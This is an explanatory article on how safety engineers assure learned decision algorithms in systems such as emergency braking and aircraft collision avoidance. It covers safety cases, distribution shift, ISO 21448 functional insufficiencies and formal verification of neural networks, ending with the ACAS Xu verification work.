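# Algorithmic behaviour in safety-related systems: how learned decision algorithms are characterised and assured

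## How safety engineers assure software, and what changes when behaviour is learned

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering concerned with showing that a machine's chance of hurting someone is acceptably low. It applies to safety-related systems, such as aircraft flight controls, car brakes, infusion pumps and reactor shutdown equipment, whose failure or wrong action can contribute to physical harm. For decades programmers wrote the software in these systems line by line, and engineers developed assurance methods for software written that way. Many of these systems now also contain learned algorithms, which are decision procedures that get their parameters from training on data or from trial and error instead of from a programmer. The established methods still cover much of the machine, but they are poorly suited to the learned part.

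### Hazards, risk and the safety case

Automatic emergency braking, for example, uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver brakes too weakly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a rule in 2024 requiring it on new cars and light trucks. In that rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA counted 1,798 deaths in rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, and 6,272 pedestrian deaths in motor vehicle crashes. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians by day and in the dark. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that the compliance deadline was still September 2029 as of April 2026, although the government was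 preparing a proposal to extend it by two years.

A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident. Emergency braking has at least two. The car may carry on towards a pedestrian without braking, or it may brake hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind. Designers usually have to trade one against the other, because a detector that reacts to fainter signs of a pedestrian will also react to more shadows. NHTSA's proposal therefore included two tests for false alarms as well as the crash-avoidance tests.

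Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety as risk below a tolerable level, which depends on what a society will accept in a given context. The report gives the example of an aircraft model that faces different thresholds in commercial and military service. Engineers reduce risk by writing safety requirements, which state what a system or component must or must not do to keep a hazard acceptably unlikely. They then present a safety case, which *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment.

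Hardware wears out and breaks at random, so engineers can measure how often a valve or relay fails and base their calculations on that rate. Software is harder to assess this way because it does not wear out. A mistake in a program causes a failure whenever the circumstances that expose it occur. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the established approach is to use more rigorous development techniques for higher safety integrity levels. These levels typically run from 1 to 4; the National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4. The level therefore reflects how carefully people built and checked the software at least as much as any observed failure rate.

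### The "4+1" principles

Several industries have their own software safety standards, with different vocabularies. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly extracted the ideas shared by standards including DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars and the cross-industry IEC 61508. They arrived at four principles, plus a fifth that governs how thoroughly to carry out the other four.

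Safety engineers start from the principle that software requirements must address the ways the software can contribute to hazards. A general requirement that software be correct can miss the particular failure that hurts people. For example, infusion pumps have a known fault called "key bounce", in which the software reads a single keystroke as several and a rate of 10 millilitres an hour becomes 100. Someone has to anticipate that failure and write a requirement against it.

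The second principle is that engineers must preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it down into detail. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road. It needs 25 metres to stop, plus 10 metres for a half-second reaction. An engineer might therefore turn "do not hit pedestrians" into "recognise a pedestrian at 35 metres and brake within half a second". On a wet road, where the car may brake at only 5 m/s², the system can meet this detailed requirement and still hit the pedestrian at about 12 metres per second (27 mph).

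Something similar happened at Warsaw in 1993, when Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, crashed on landing even though its software worked exactly as specified. The software had to stop the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying in the air. In the simplified account that Hawkins and colleagues give, it released the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it released the reversers only on the weight condition. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, with weight on one gear, on a runway so wet that the wheel slid without spinning up. Neither condition was met, the pilots could not override the software, and two people died.

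Third, the software must meet its requirements, which engineers show by testing, expert review and sometimes mathematical proof. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because a software error shut down its descent engines early. Investigators judged that NASA's testers had not tested the software rigorously enough, especially with the brief false signals that touchdown sensors can produce.

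Software can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement covers, so the fourth principle is that engineers should look for hazardous behaviour introduced by the design itself. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But a restart erased the record of the fault, so when the backup also failed, the software went back to using the first accelerometer.

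The "+1" principle is that confidence in the software should match its contribution to risk. The primary flight computer on the Boeing 777 has no backup, so its makers needed the highest level of assurance, including mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear station in Britain, a separate hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection. The two were unlikely to fail together, so the engineers could accept somewhat less evidence for the software.

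Conventional projects rely heavily on traceability. Developers keep a record that links each hazard to a requirement, each requirement to more detailed ones, and those to code and tests. A reviewer can use it to find out why a line of code is there. Hawkins and colleagues found traceability in all the standards, though the links usually record only that one requirement was derived from another, and seldom why the derived requirement preserves the purpose of the original. This is the gap that appeared at Warsaw. They also found that the standards offer the least guidance on looking for hazards within the software design. Conventional practice is therefore incomplete, though it still sets a demanding standard for learned algorithms.

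### What training puts in place of code

Suppose that the braking system recognises pedestrians in camera images with a neural network. The network is a model, here meaning a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. Large vision models have millions or billions of them. In supervised learning people first label a collection of examples, in this case by marking the pedestrians in each image. A loss function then scores how wrong the model's output is on each example, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the average score small:

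$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the model, $\theta$ its parameters, $L$ the loss and $N$ the number of training examples. The procedure rarely reduces the average loss to zero. Even when it does, the model may make mistakes on new images, so developers hold back some labelled examples as test data. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network that publishes guidance on autonomous systems, adds another set, called verification data, which assurers can use independently of the development team.

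Because the formula takes an average, rare cases have little effect on it, even when they matter for safety. If one training image in a thousand shows a wheelchair user crossing at night, missing all of them adds only a tenth of a percentage point to a model's error rate. Unless the developers weight such images more heavily or collect more of them, correcting these errors would do little to lower the average that training minimises.

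In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent takes actions in an environment, usually a simulator at first, and receives numerical rewards rather than labelled answers. Training adjusts the agent's parameters to increase the total reward over time. A braking controller might gain reward for stopping short of obstacles and lose some for braking harshly. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each observed situation to an action. Its quality depends heavily on whether the reward captures what the designers wanted.

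With either method, engineers can no longer trace requirements through to code. The code that programmers write to run a neural network is largely generic arithmetic, and the Safety Critical Systems Club considers existing software standards adequate for most of it. The code would be the same for a network that recognises pedestrians and one that ignores them. The two networks would differ only in their parameters, and no reviewer can trace an individual parameter back to a hazard. According to the club, the training data (or the reward) encode the requirements implicitly, so nobody can check them as they would a written specification, and a complete written specification usually does not exist.

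The third principle also changes. A test of conventional code normally passes or fails against a stated requirement, while a learned classifier has an error rate. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark, whereas the most critical conventional subsystems aim for failure rates below $10^{-9}$. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first is per image and engineers normally state the second per hour of operation. A braking system also processes many images of the same pedestrian, but errors on successive images are mostly not independent, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame is likely to do so in the next. If the errors were independent, a few frames would close much of the gap. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based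 autonomy*, still see gaps to close before AI-based systems reach the integrity of conventional ones, and hope only that combining extended methods will partly reduce them.

Assurance also depends on whether a model keeps learning after release. Developers of a frozen model fix its parameters before release, so the model they tested is the one people use until the next update. A continuously learning model keeps adjusting its parameters in service, so evidence from before release describes an earlier version. The club suggests letting such a model learn only from inputs sufficiently similar to those it has already processed, so that its range widens gradually. A frozen model can't adapt to the new kinds of vehicle and obstacle that keep appearing on roads, so the National Academies want an outer loop in which developers collect novel cases, retrain the model and verify it again. Each round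 produces a new variant and reduces the confidence that tests on older variants provide, so the club recommends rerunning a minimum set of tests every time.

### The conditions in which evidence holds

Evidence about a learned algorithm always applies to some range of conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, in which a system is meant to work. A driver assistance system's domain might be motorways in daylight and good weather. The operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs in use. Two cars with the same domain can have quite different profiles if one belongs to a commuter and the other to a night-shift taxi driver.

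Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it meets in use. The National Academies list three causes: the training data may cover part of the domain poorly, they may come from a simulator that differs from the real world, or the mix of cases may change. A change in the mix can raise the error rate even when every input is familiar. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 10 per cent at night. On a test set with 5 per cent night images, it misses 1.45 per cent overall. In a car that encounters half its pedestrians at night, the same detector misses 5.5 per cent. The example is realistic, since NHTSA attributes 77 per cent of US pedestrian deaths to crashes in the dark.

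Some shifts between training data and service data are harmless. Developers often add synthetic examples of rare dangers to the training data, so service data will differ from it even when nothing is wrong. Service data can also match the training data on a statistical test but mean something different.

### Three levels of description

"The behaviour of the system" can refer to the behaviour of a network, a car or something in between. The Safety Critical Systems Club separates three levels. The lowest, the computation level, concerns the mapping from an input to an output, and work at this level mostly aims to prevent faults. The autonomy architecture level covers the parts that connect computations to the rest of the machine and tolerate their faults. The highest, the platform level, concerns what the finished machine should and should not do to its surroundings.

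In emergency braking, the pedestrian detector is a computation. Checking for a blocked camera lens, or comparing the camera's detections with the radar's, is part of the architecture. The platform is the car, and engineers can assess whether anyone gets hit only at that level. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the error may be harmless because the radar detects them, while on a wet road the car may still hit someone the detector correctly identified.

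The club offers the levels as a way to find assurance objectives and does not expect developers to organise their work around them. In 2022 it judged that the objectives were not yet proven through use. It has since issued a new version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024).

Within the lowest level, the guidance also distinguishes an algorithm from a computation. The algorithm is the procedure, such as a particular trained network, and the computation is its physical embodiment, together with the supporting software and the chips that run it. Developers often train and test a network on large graphics processors, then install it in the car on a smaller chip that stores numbers less precisely. The rounding can change an output near a decision boundary, and some graphics processors do not give identical results on repeated runs. Test results from the laboratory machine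 therefore apply to the car only if someone has checked that the two machines' outputs agree.

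## What counts as the behaviour of a learned algorithm

The same network can give different outputs on a laboratory machine and on a car's chip, so "the behaviour of the network" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which is meant. People also use "behaviour" for the procedure inside the network, for how the network and the car affect each other, and for what the whole system does, including its other software and its human helpers. Legislators use the word loosely too, as in the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" in the European Union's machinery regulation. A claim about a learned algorithm can be true in one of these senses and false in another, so evidence for it in one sense does not establish it in the others.

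### Five meanings in one braking system

In the emergency braking system, a network takes a camera image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a pedestrian ahead. The car brakes if the score is at least 0.5. It is travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road and needs 35 metres to react and stop.

In the most abstract sense, the network's behaviour is an ideal function, worked out in exact arithmetic:

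$$f_\theta : X \to [0,1]$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible images and $\theta$ the parameters. Once training has fixed $\theta$, the function assigns a score to every possible image, including those that no camera will ever take. Nobody can list these scores, because even a black-and-white camera with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey can produce more than $10^{2{,}400{,}000}$ different images.

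The car runs a computed function instead, which differs from the ideal one by a rounding error that depends on the hardware $h$ and on the image:

$$\hat f_{\theta,h}(x) = f_\theta(x) + \varepsilon_h(x)$$

If an image's ideal score is 0.503 and the chip's error is −0.005, the computed score is 0.498, and the car does not brake for a pedestrian that the ideal function detects. Such cases are rare, but they are one reason a mathematical proof about a network can fail on real hardware.

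Behaviour can also mean the internal procedure, the sequence of steps that turns an image into a score. A network computes in layers, each working on the output of the one before:

$$f_\theta = g_L \circ g_{L-1} \circ \dots \circ g_1$$

If nearly all the pedestrians in the 10,000 test images are on zebra crossings, the network on the car's chip could give the right answer on every image by responding to the stripes. Its outputs would then distinguish the test images with pedestrians from those without, but its procedure would not be recognising people. The procedure matters to safety only because engineers cannot check every possible image, and it is a guide to what the network will do with the images they have not tried.

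The closed loop adds the car and the road. Let $s_t$ be the state of the car and its surroundings at time $t$, $c$ the camera, $b$ the rule that turns scores into braking commands $a_t$, and $m$ the physics of motion, with $w_t$ standing for whatever other road users do:

$$x_t = c(s_t), \qquad a_t = b\big(\hat f_{\theta,h}(x_t)\big), \qquad s_{t+1} = m(s_t, a_t, w_t)$$

Each braking command now affects the next image. Suppose the network responds to human shapes, but learned them from a camera on a level car. Hard braking tips the nose down, the tilted view lowers the score below 0.5, and the brakes release. The car levels out, the score recovers and the brakes come on again. If they are on for half the time, the average deceleration is 4 m/s² instead of 8. A car that first detects a pedestrian at 35 metres travels 10 metres before braking, brakes over the remaining 25, and hits the pedestrian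 at about 14 metres per second (32 mph). The loop fails to stop the car in time even though the procedure recognises people in ordinary images. Footage from a car that never braked hard would not reveal the problem.

Finally, there is the whole system. Other software and people issue commands $u_t$ of their own, and some rule $r$ settles which command reaches the brakes:

$$a_t = r\big(b(\hat f_{\theta,h}(x_t)),\, u_t\big)$$

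After engineers correct for the tilt, the car may stop within 35 metres in every track test. But it will still hit the pedestrian if a startled driver stamps on the accelerator and the software treats that as an override.

Robotaxis provide real examples at this level. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) counts the vehicle and its runtime support as a single item. It describes cars in San Francisco that stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, and obstructed emergency crews as a result. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference. Nobody definitively showed that any of them had injured someone, but a car that avoids a crash by stopping can still delay an ambulance. In another case, a concert elsewhere in the city overloaded the mobile phone network and left many robotaxis stranded.

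Researchers tend to choose the meaning of "behaviour" that suits their methods. *Position* (2026), a paper for the ICML machine learning conference, defines behaviour as patterns of action arising from the interaction between an agent and its environment, which excludes the ideal function. That interaction is the right place to look for harm, since a score alone cannot injure anyone. But evidence about the ideal function or the computed one is usually much easier to obtain, so a safety case will contain a lot of it and must include an argument linking it to behaviour on the road.

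### Failure and its probability

To say that an algorithm fails, someone must first state what it should have done. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes a requirement as a contract: whenever an input $x$ satisfies some assumptions $A$, the output must satisfy some guarantee $G$. For the braking network, $A$ might be that a pedestrian is in the car's path, within 35 metres and in view of a clean lens, and $G$ that the score is at least 0.5. A failure is an input on which the algorithm violates the requirement, so the failures form a set:

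$$F = \{x : A(x) \text{ holds and } G(x, \hat f_{\theta,h}(x)) \text{ does not}\}$$

The failure probability is the share of the operational profile that this set makes up. If $P(x)$ is how often input $x$ occurs in use, then, counting only the inputs to which the requirement applies,

$$p = \frac{\sum_{x \in F} P(x)}{\sum_{x : A(x)} P(x)}$$

Retraining the network changes $F$, while driving the same car in a different city changes $P$. Either can change $p$.

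Counting failures in a set of tests weights every tested input equally, so the result can differ greatly from $p$ when the tests contain a different mix of conditions from the road. For example, the detector did worse in a car often driven at night than on its mostly daytime test set. Burton advises choosing test inputs that reflect the expected distribution. He adds that nobody can fully characterise that distribution for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

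The same definition works for the closed loop if $x$ stands for a whole encounter instead of one image and $G$ becomes "the car does not hit the pedestrian". The probability for single images does not determine the probability for encounters. A detector that processes 30 images a second might miss the pedestrian in one image out of every 30, which delays braking by a thirtieth of a second at most. It might instead miss 15 in a row out of every 450, which is the same rate per image but can delay braking by half a second, or 10 metres at 20 metres per second. For this reason Burton wants requirements on a pedestrian detector to state how many consecutive errors the car can tolerate.

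### Training data in place of a specification

Writing $G$ down is often the hardest part. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, argues that conventional assurance assumes a complete specification of what the software should do with any input. Developers use learning for tasks where they cannot write one, such as finding people in images. Instead, they write a short, high-level requirement and gather examples. Adelard concludes that the training data serve as the network's specification, because they determine what it does, and expects this specification to differ in places from what the designers intended.

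Nobody can therefore trace design intent into the model. Adelard considers it very difficult, or even meaningless, to attribute a wrong output to particular weights. It therefore calls the notion of a fault in an AI component "contestable". A fault is ordinarily a defect introduced during design, and nobody designed the weights. Adelard prefers the term "error", meaning any behaviour that does not meet the design intent. Correcting an error is harder than correcting a line of code, because retraining affects the outputs on all inputs and is likely to introduce new errors. Adelard judges that AI components cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software except in the simplest applications. It still sees a role for them in nuclear operations where they reduce overall risk.

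Most of this is convincing, but calling training data a "specification" overstates how well they express what engineers want. If the people labelling the images missed 2 per cent of the pedestrians at night, a network that reproduced their labels perfectly would meet the "specification", but engineers would still say it was wrong because they would judge it by what they wanted.

Adelard also reasons that if someone could state the expected output for every input, a conventional program could probably do the job. Such a specification is missing for recognising pedestrians in images, but the car's behaviour is much easier to specify, because anyone can check whether the car hit a pedestrian without being able to define one in pixels. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, similarly recommend analysing hazards at the level of the vehicle's behaviour, because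 engineers can write a safety goal there before they know whether a broken wire, a weak sensor or a badly trained network might violate it.

### Whether failures are random

Adelard accepts that a frozen network's failures are systematic in principle. The same input produces the same output, apart from slight variations between runs on some graphics processors. But nobody can say precisely which inputs lead to failure, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as random.

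This is sound for estimating $p$, because the randomness comes from which inputs occur, and the formula for $p$ already includes that randomness. Engineers have long reasoned in a similar way about conventional programs, whose bugs are also deterministic.

Problems start when people also assume that failures are independent, as is common in calculations about hardware. Two relays that each stick on 1 per cent of demands, for unrelated reasons, will both stick on 0.01 per cent. Two copies of one network given the same image will fail together, so the second copy adds no protection. Adelard also warns about common causes of failure, noting that developers can train a second network on different data, or on the same data in a different order, but can't predict how much difference this will make.

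A fleet of cars has the same problem. If 1 per cent of a year's encounters with pedestrians happen in falling snow, and the network misses every pedestrian in snow and none otherwise, its average failure probability for the year is 1 per cent. If 10,000 cars each meet one pedestrian on a snowy morning, independent failures at that rate would produce about 100 misses, but the cars would actually miss all 10,000 pedestrians. The annual average, though correct, would therefore not help anyone plan for that morning.

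Treating failures as random can also discourage people from looking for causes. Adelard calls a systematic analysis "essentially impossible". That is fair if it means listing every input on which a large network fails, but a partial analysis is often possible. Someone who notices that the misses happen in snow can collect more snowy images or forbid the system to operate in snow, without knowing about every other failure. A single failure probability is therefore reasonable for estimating how often a network will fail under a known profile, but a poor basis for decisions about backups, fleets or repairs.

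### Insufficient specification and insufficient performance

Car makers found some years ago that the term "fault" does not cover everything that can make a car dangerous. ISO 26262, their main standard for electronic systems, addresses harm from malfunctions, which it treats as failures or departures from the design intent. As Koopman and Widen point out, this implicitly assumes that a system that carries out its design intent perfectly will be safe. But a car with a camera can be dangerous even when nothing is broken and every program runs as written.

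A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases and divides their causes into two kinds of "functional insufficiency". An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. One example in the 2021 draft is a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because nobody specified them. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the short range of a front radar (*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, 2024).

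Either kind can have no effect until the car meets a triggering condition. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of a detector that misses too many obstacles. An obstacle, together with bad weather or an unusual appearance, causes a wrong output, which then contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. This fits the definition of failure above, with the triggering conditions determining which inputs are in $F$. The account also covers cases that the definition leaves out, in which a car meets an incomplete requirement but still does harm.

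Nolte and colleagues describe an automated car passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The specification does not mention hidden areas where a pedestrian might be, so the car drives too fast to stop. A better detector would not help much, because the camera can't see the pedestrian until it is too late. Somebody has to specify how the car should respond to hidden areas, for instance by slowing down. A hand-written program with the same specification would have the same problem. Nolte and colleagues use the case to argue that engineers blame AI for some risks that come from the unpredictability of the road.

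Performance insufficiencies and insufficiencies of specification are harder to separate inside a learned component. Suppose the written requirement is to detect pedestrians, and the training images include no wheelchair users. A network that misses wheelchair users has a performance insufficiency if it is judged against the written requirement. If the training data are the specification, as Adelard holds, it has an insufficiency of specification. The obvious remedy in both cases is to collect images of wheelchair users, but the type of insufficiency may determine whether the people who write the requirements or the people who train the network have to act.

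The boundary between an insufficiency and a fault is also partly a convention. In the draft, ISO conceded that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but argued that they need a separate standard because they require different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that keeping the activities and documents of two frameworks consistent takes extra work.

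More fundamentally, the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour". Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that the standard uses the term to define hazards, triggering conditions and both kinds of insufficiency, while its diagrams explain hazardous behaviour through those same terms. They propose starting from harm, so that a hazard is a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard. They also stress that omissions count. For example, a car that keeps its usual distance from a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof is behaving hazardously, even though it has done nothing new. ISO currently lists the standard as due for revision.

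### Studying machines as ethologists study animals

Engineers compare a system's behaviour with what was intended, so they mostly find what they thought to ask about. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposes that scientists also study machines empirically, much as ethologists study animals. Companies often keep their models and training data secret, so outsiders can see only inputs and outputs. Even someone with the source code may be unable to predict what an algorithm will do, especially if it changes its surroundings. Developers mostly measure how well a system performs its intended task. Rahwan and colleagues want a wider range of measures, along with the randomised experiments and observational studies that behavioural scientists use.

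Some researchers who study the behaviour of learned algorithms borrow their framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, who asked four questions about any animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. If a car brakes at shadows, an investigator could ask which features of the image trigger the braking, which training examples taught the system to respond that way, what the developers gained by accepting the behaviour (perhaps fewer missed pedestrians), and whether it came from an earlier network that they reused.

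*Is this machine playing?* (2026) applies the method literally, though to software agents that pose no physical danger. The researchers left 13 AI agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no particular objective in their instructions. They recorded the state of the world, each agent's transcript and the notes it kept, then sorted the activities into an ethogram, the catalogue of behaviours that ethologists compile for a species. Unlike field biologists, they could start every agent from identical conditions and replay each run in full.

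In safety work, an observer without a checklist might notice a car braking, releasing and braking again, even if no requirement mentions it. This would help with the search for hazards that the design itself introduces, which Hawkins and colleagues found to be the weakest part of conventional practice. But safety engineers, unlike ethologists, have to decide whether the behaviour they observe is a failure, and they need a requirement to do that. Observation is also a slow way to find rare events, since a failure that occurs once in a million hours will probably not appear in a thousand hours of watching. According to *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), computer scientists, economists, psychologists and others study AI behaviour with different standards of evidence and seldom use results from other disciplines.

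### Where gaps can open

Something can go wrong at each step between what people want from a learned algorithm and what it does in service.

The people who label images make thousands of small decisions when turning a system's intended behaviour into training data. For example, they must decide whether to count a cyclist waiting at the kerb as a pedestrian, and whether to count a person whose feet are just visible under a van. Developers also choose how many extra examples of rare dangers to include.

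Training selects one set of parameters out of many that would fit the examples about equally well but can give different results on other images. Adelard gives the example of a medical network that is meant to detect anomalies in X-ray images but instead learns to detect the name of the hospital that submitted most of the positive cases. Developers who start from another company's trained network may also inherit responses to data they have never seen.

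The model and the hardware differ in more than rounding. For example, if the laboratory and the car use different programs to shrink the camera image, every input to the network changes slightly.

Moving from hardware to closed loop is difficult because recorded footage shows the results of someone else's driving. Once the network controls the brakes, its mistakes affect the images it receives next. If the car brakes late, it gets closer to a pedestrian than the careful drivers who recorded the training images ever did, and the network has to interpret views absent from its training data.

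A closed loop that works in trials can still fail in service. A garage may refit the camera at a slightly different angle, or drivers may pay less attention as they come to trust the system. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in ordinary service, after years of testing. Koopman and Widen write that conventional safety arguments often rely on a human operator to stay within the operational design domain, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. Without a human driver, the car has to detect when conditions fall outside its domain, sometimes at short notice, and still respond in an acceptably safe way.

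## Mathematical proof about trained networks

Nobody can run a network on every image a camera might take, but for some networks a mathematical proof can cover an infinite set of inputs at once. This method is formal verification, and the programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers. Trained networks suit it in one respect, because once training has fixed the parameters, the network is an explicit formula that a verifier can analyse even if nobody understands why the network recognises pedestrians.

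### What a verifier proves

A verification problem consists of a network $f$, a set $D$ of inputs and a set $P$ of acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to establish that

$$f(x) \in P \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

A single counterexample, meaning an input in $D$ with an unacceptable output, refutes the claim. In Burton's contract, $D$ contains the inputs that satisfy the assumptions and $P$ expresses the guarantee. A proof shows that the set of failures is empty, so the failure probability is zero under any operational profile. Engineers can infer much less about that probability from a counterexample, because the input may rarely occur.

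A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier can put a false proof into a safety case. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown" for a true property, which wastes an engineer's time.

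Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. They take one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, let every pixel vary by up to a small amount $\delta$, and try to prove that the network's answer is the same for every resulting image.

Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without such functions a network would be a linear formula, and finding its largest output would be easy. A very small network shows the difficulty. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and computes

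$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Suppose $y$ must never exceed 1.5. The simplest approach is to track the range of each quantity. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. It allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which is impossible because the first needs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, while the second needs $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$.

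Splitting the problem into two cases gives an exact bound. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second term is zero and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first term is zero and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1 and the requirement holds. However, the computation needed can grow quickly with the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ cases, about $10^{90}$.

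### Solvers, bounds and branching

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known method can therefore take exponentially long in the worst case, and researchers aim to make that case rare.

Katz and colleagues' own method, Reluplex, is solver-based. It writes the network and the negation of the property as a list of constraints, then looks for an input that satisfies them all. Such an input is a counterexample, and if none exists the property holds. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and allows their values to temporarily break the ReLU relation. It repairs one violated constraint at a time, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repairing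 it five times. It also tightens the range of each variable, which often settles whether a ReLU is on or off without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that they could split about 10 per cent of the ReLUs and settle the property without splitting the rest.

Reluplex was compared with five existing solvers on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours per problem. It solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of the other solvers, a commercial optimiser called Gurobi, solved three.

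Bound propagation works forwards from the inputs, layer by layer, and calculates limits on what each layer can produce. Tracking ranges is its crudest form. Better versions carry linear formulas in place of plain numbers. In the small network above, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never exceeds $(z+1)/2$ when $z$ is between −1 and 1, so

$$y \le \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 1}{2} + \frac{(x_2 - x_1) + 1}{2} = 1$$

The inputs cancel because the formulas preserve the connection between the two terms, which the ranges lost. Here the method finds the exact maximum without splitting. In larger networks the straight-line bounds are usually loose, so bound propagation, though fast and sound, is incomplete.

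Branch-and-bound combines this with splitting. The verifier first computes quick bounds on the whole problem. If they are too loose, it divides the problem, for example into one case where a ReLU is on and another where it is off, and bounds each part again. It splits further only where the bounds are still too loose. A graphics processor can work on many parts at once, which has made this the leading approach. The best tools in the two latest rounds of VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers, took this approach, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

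### ACAS Xu, one advisory at a time

Much of what researchers know about verifying safety-related networks comes from a single example, ACAS Xu. All large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of impending mid-air collisions. ACAS X is a newer design, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft, which avoids collisions by turning left or right. Its developers computed the best action for a huge number of situations in advance and stored the answers in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which worried them because certified aircraft computers have little memory, so they trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) puts the compression at a factor of 1,000.

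Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two more quantities determine which network to use: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine settings, and the previous advisory, which has five. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

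Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because no number of samples can rule out a fault in a continuous range of inputs. They wrote ten properties and tried to prove them with Reluplex.

Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks checked outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying either towards the aircraft or away from it at a lower speed. It also proved that one network always commands a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Proving another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, took more than four days of computing for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. One search found a counterexample, an input for which a network's output differed from the original table. Simulations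 had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The second property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Unexpectedly, it was false for 35 of the 36 networks reported. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and a previous turn can carry over even when the intruder is distant. The error was in the property. No verifier could have discovered this, because a verifier only checks the network against the property it is given. Leaving out a necessary property is worse, because there is no counterexample to prompt anyone to look again.

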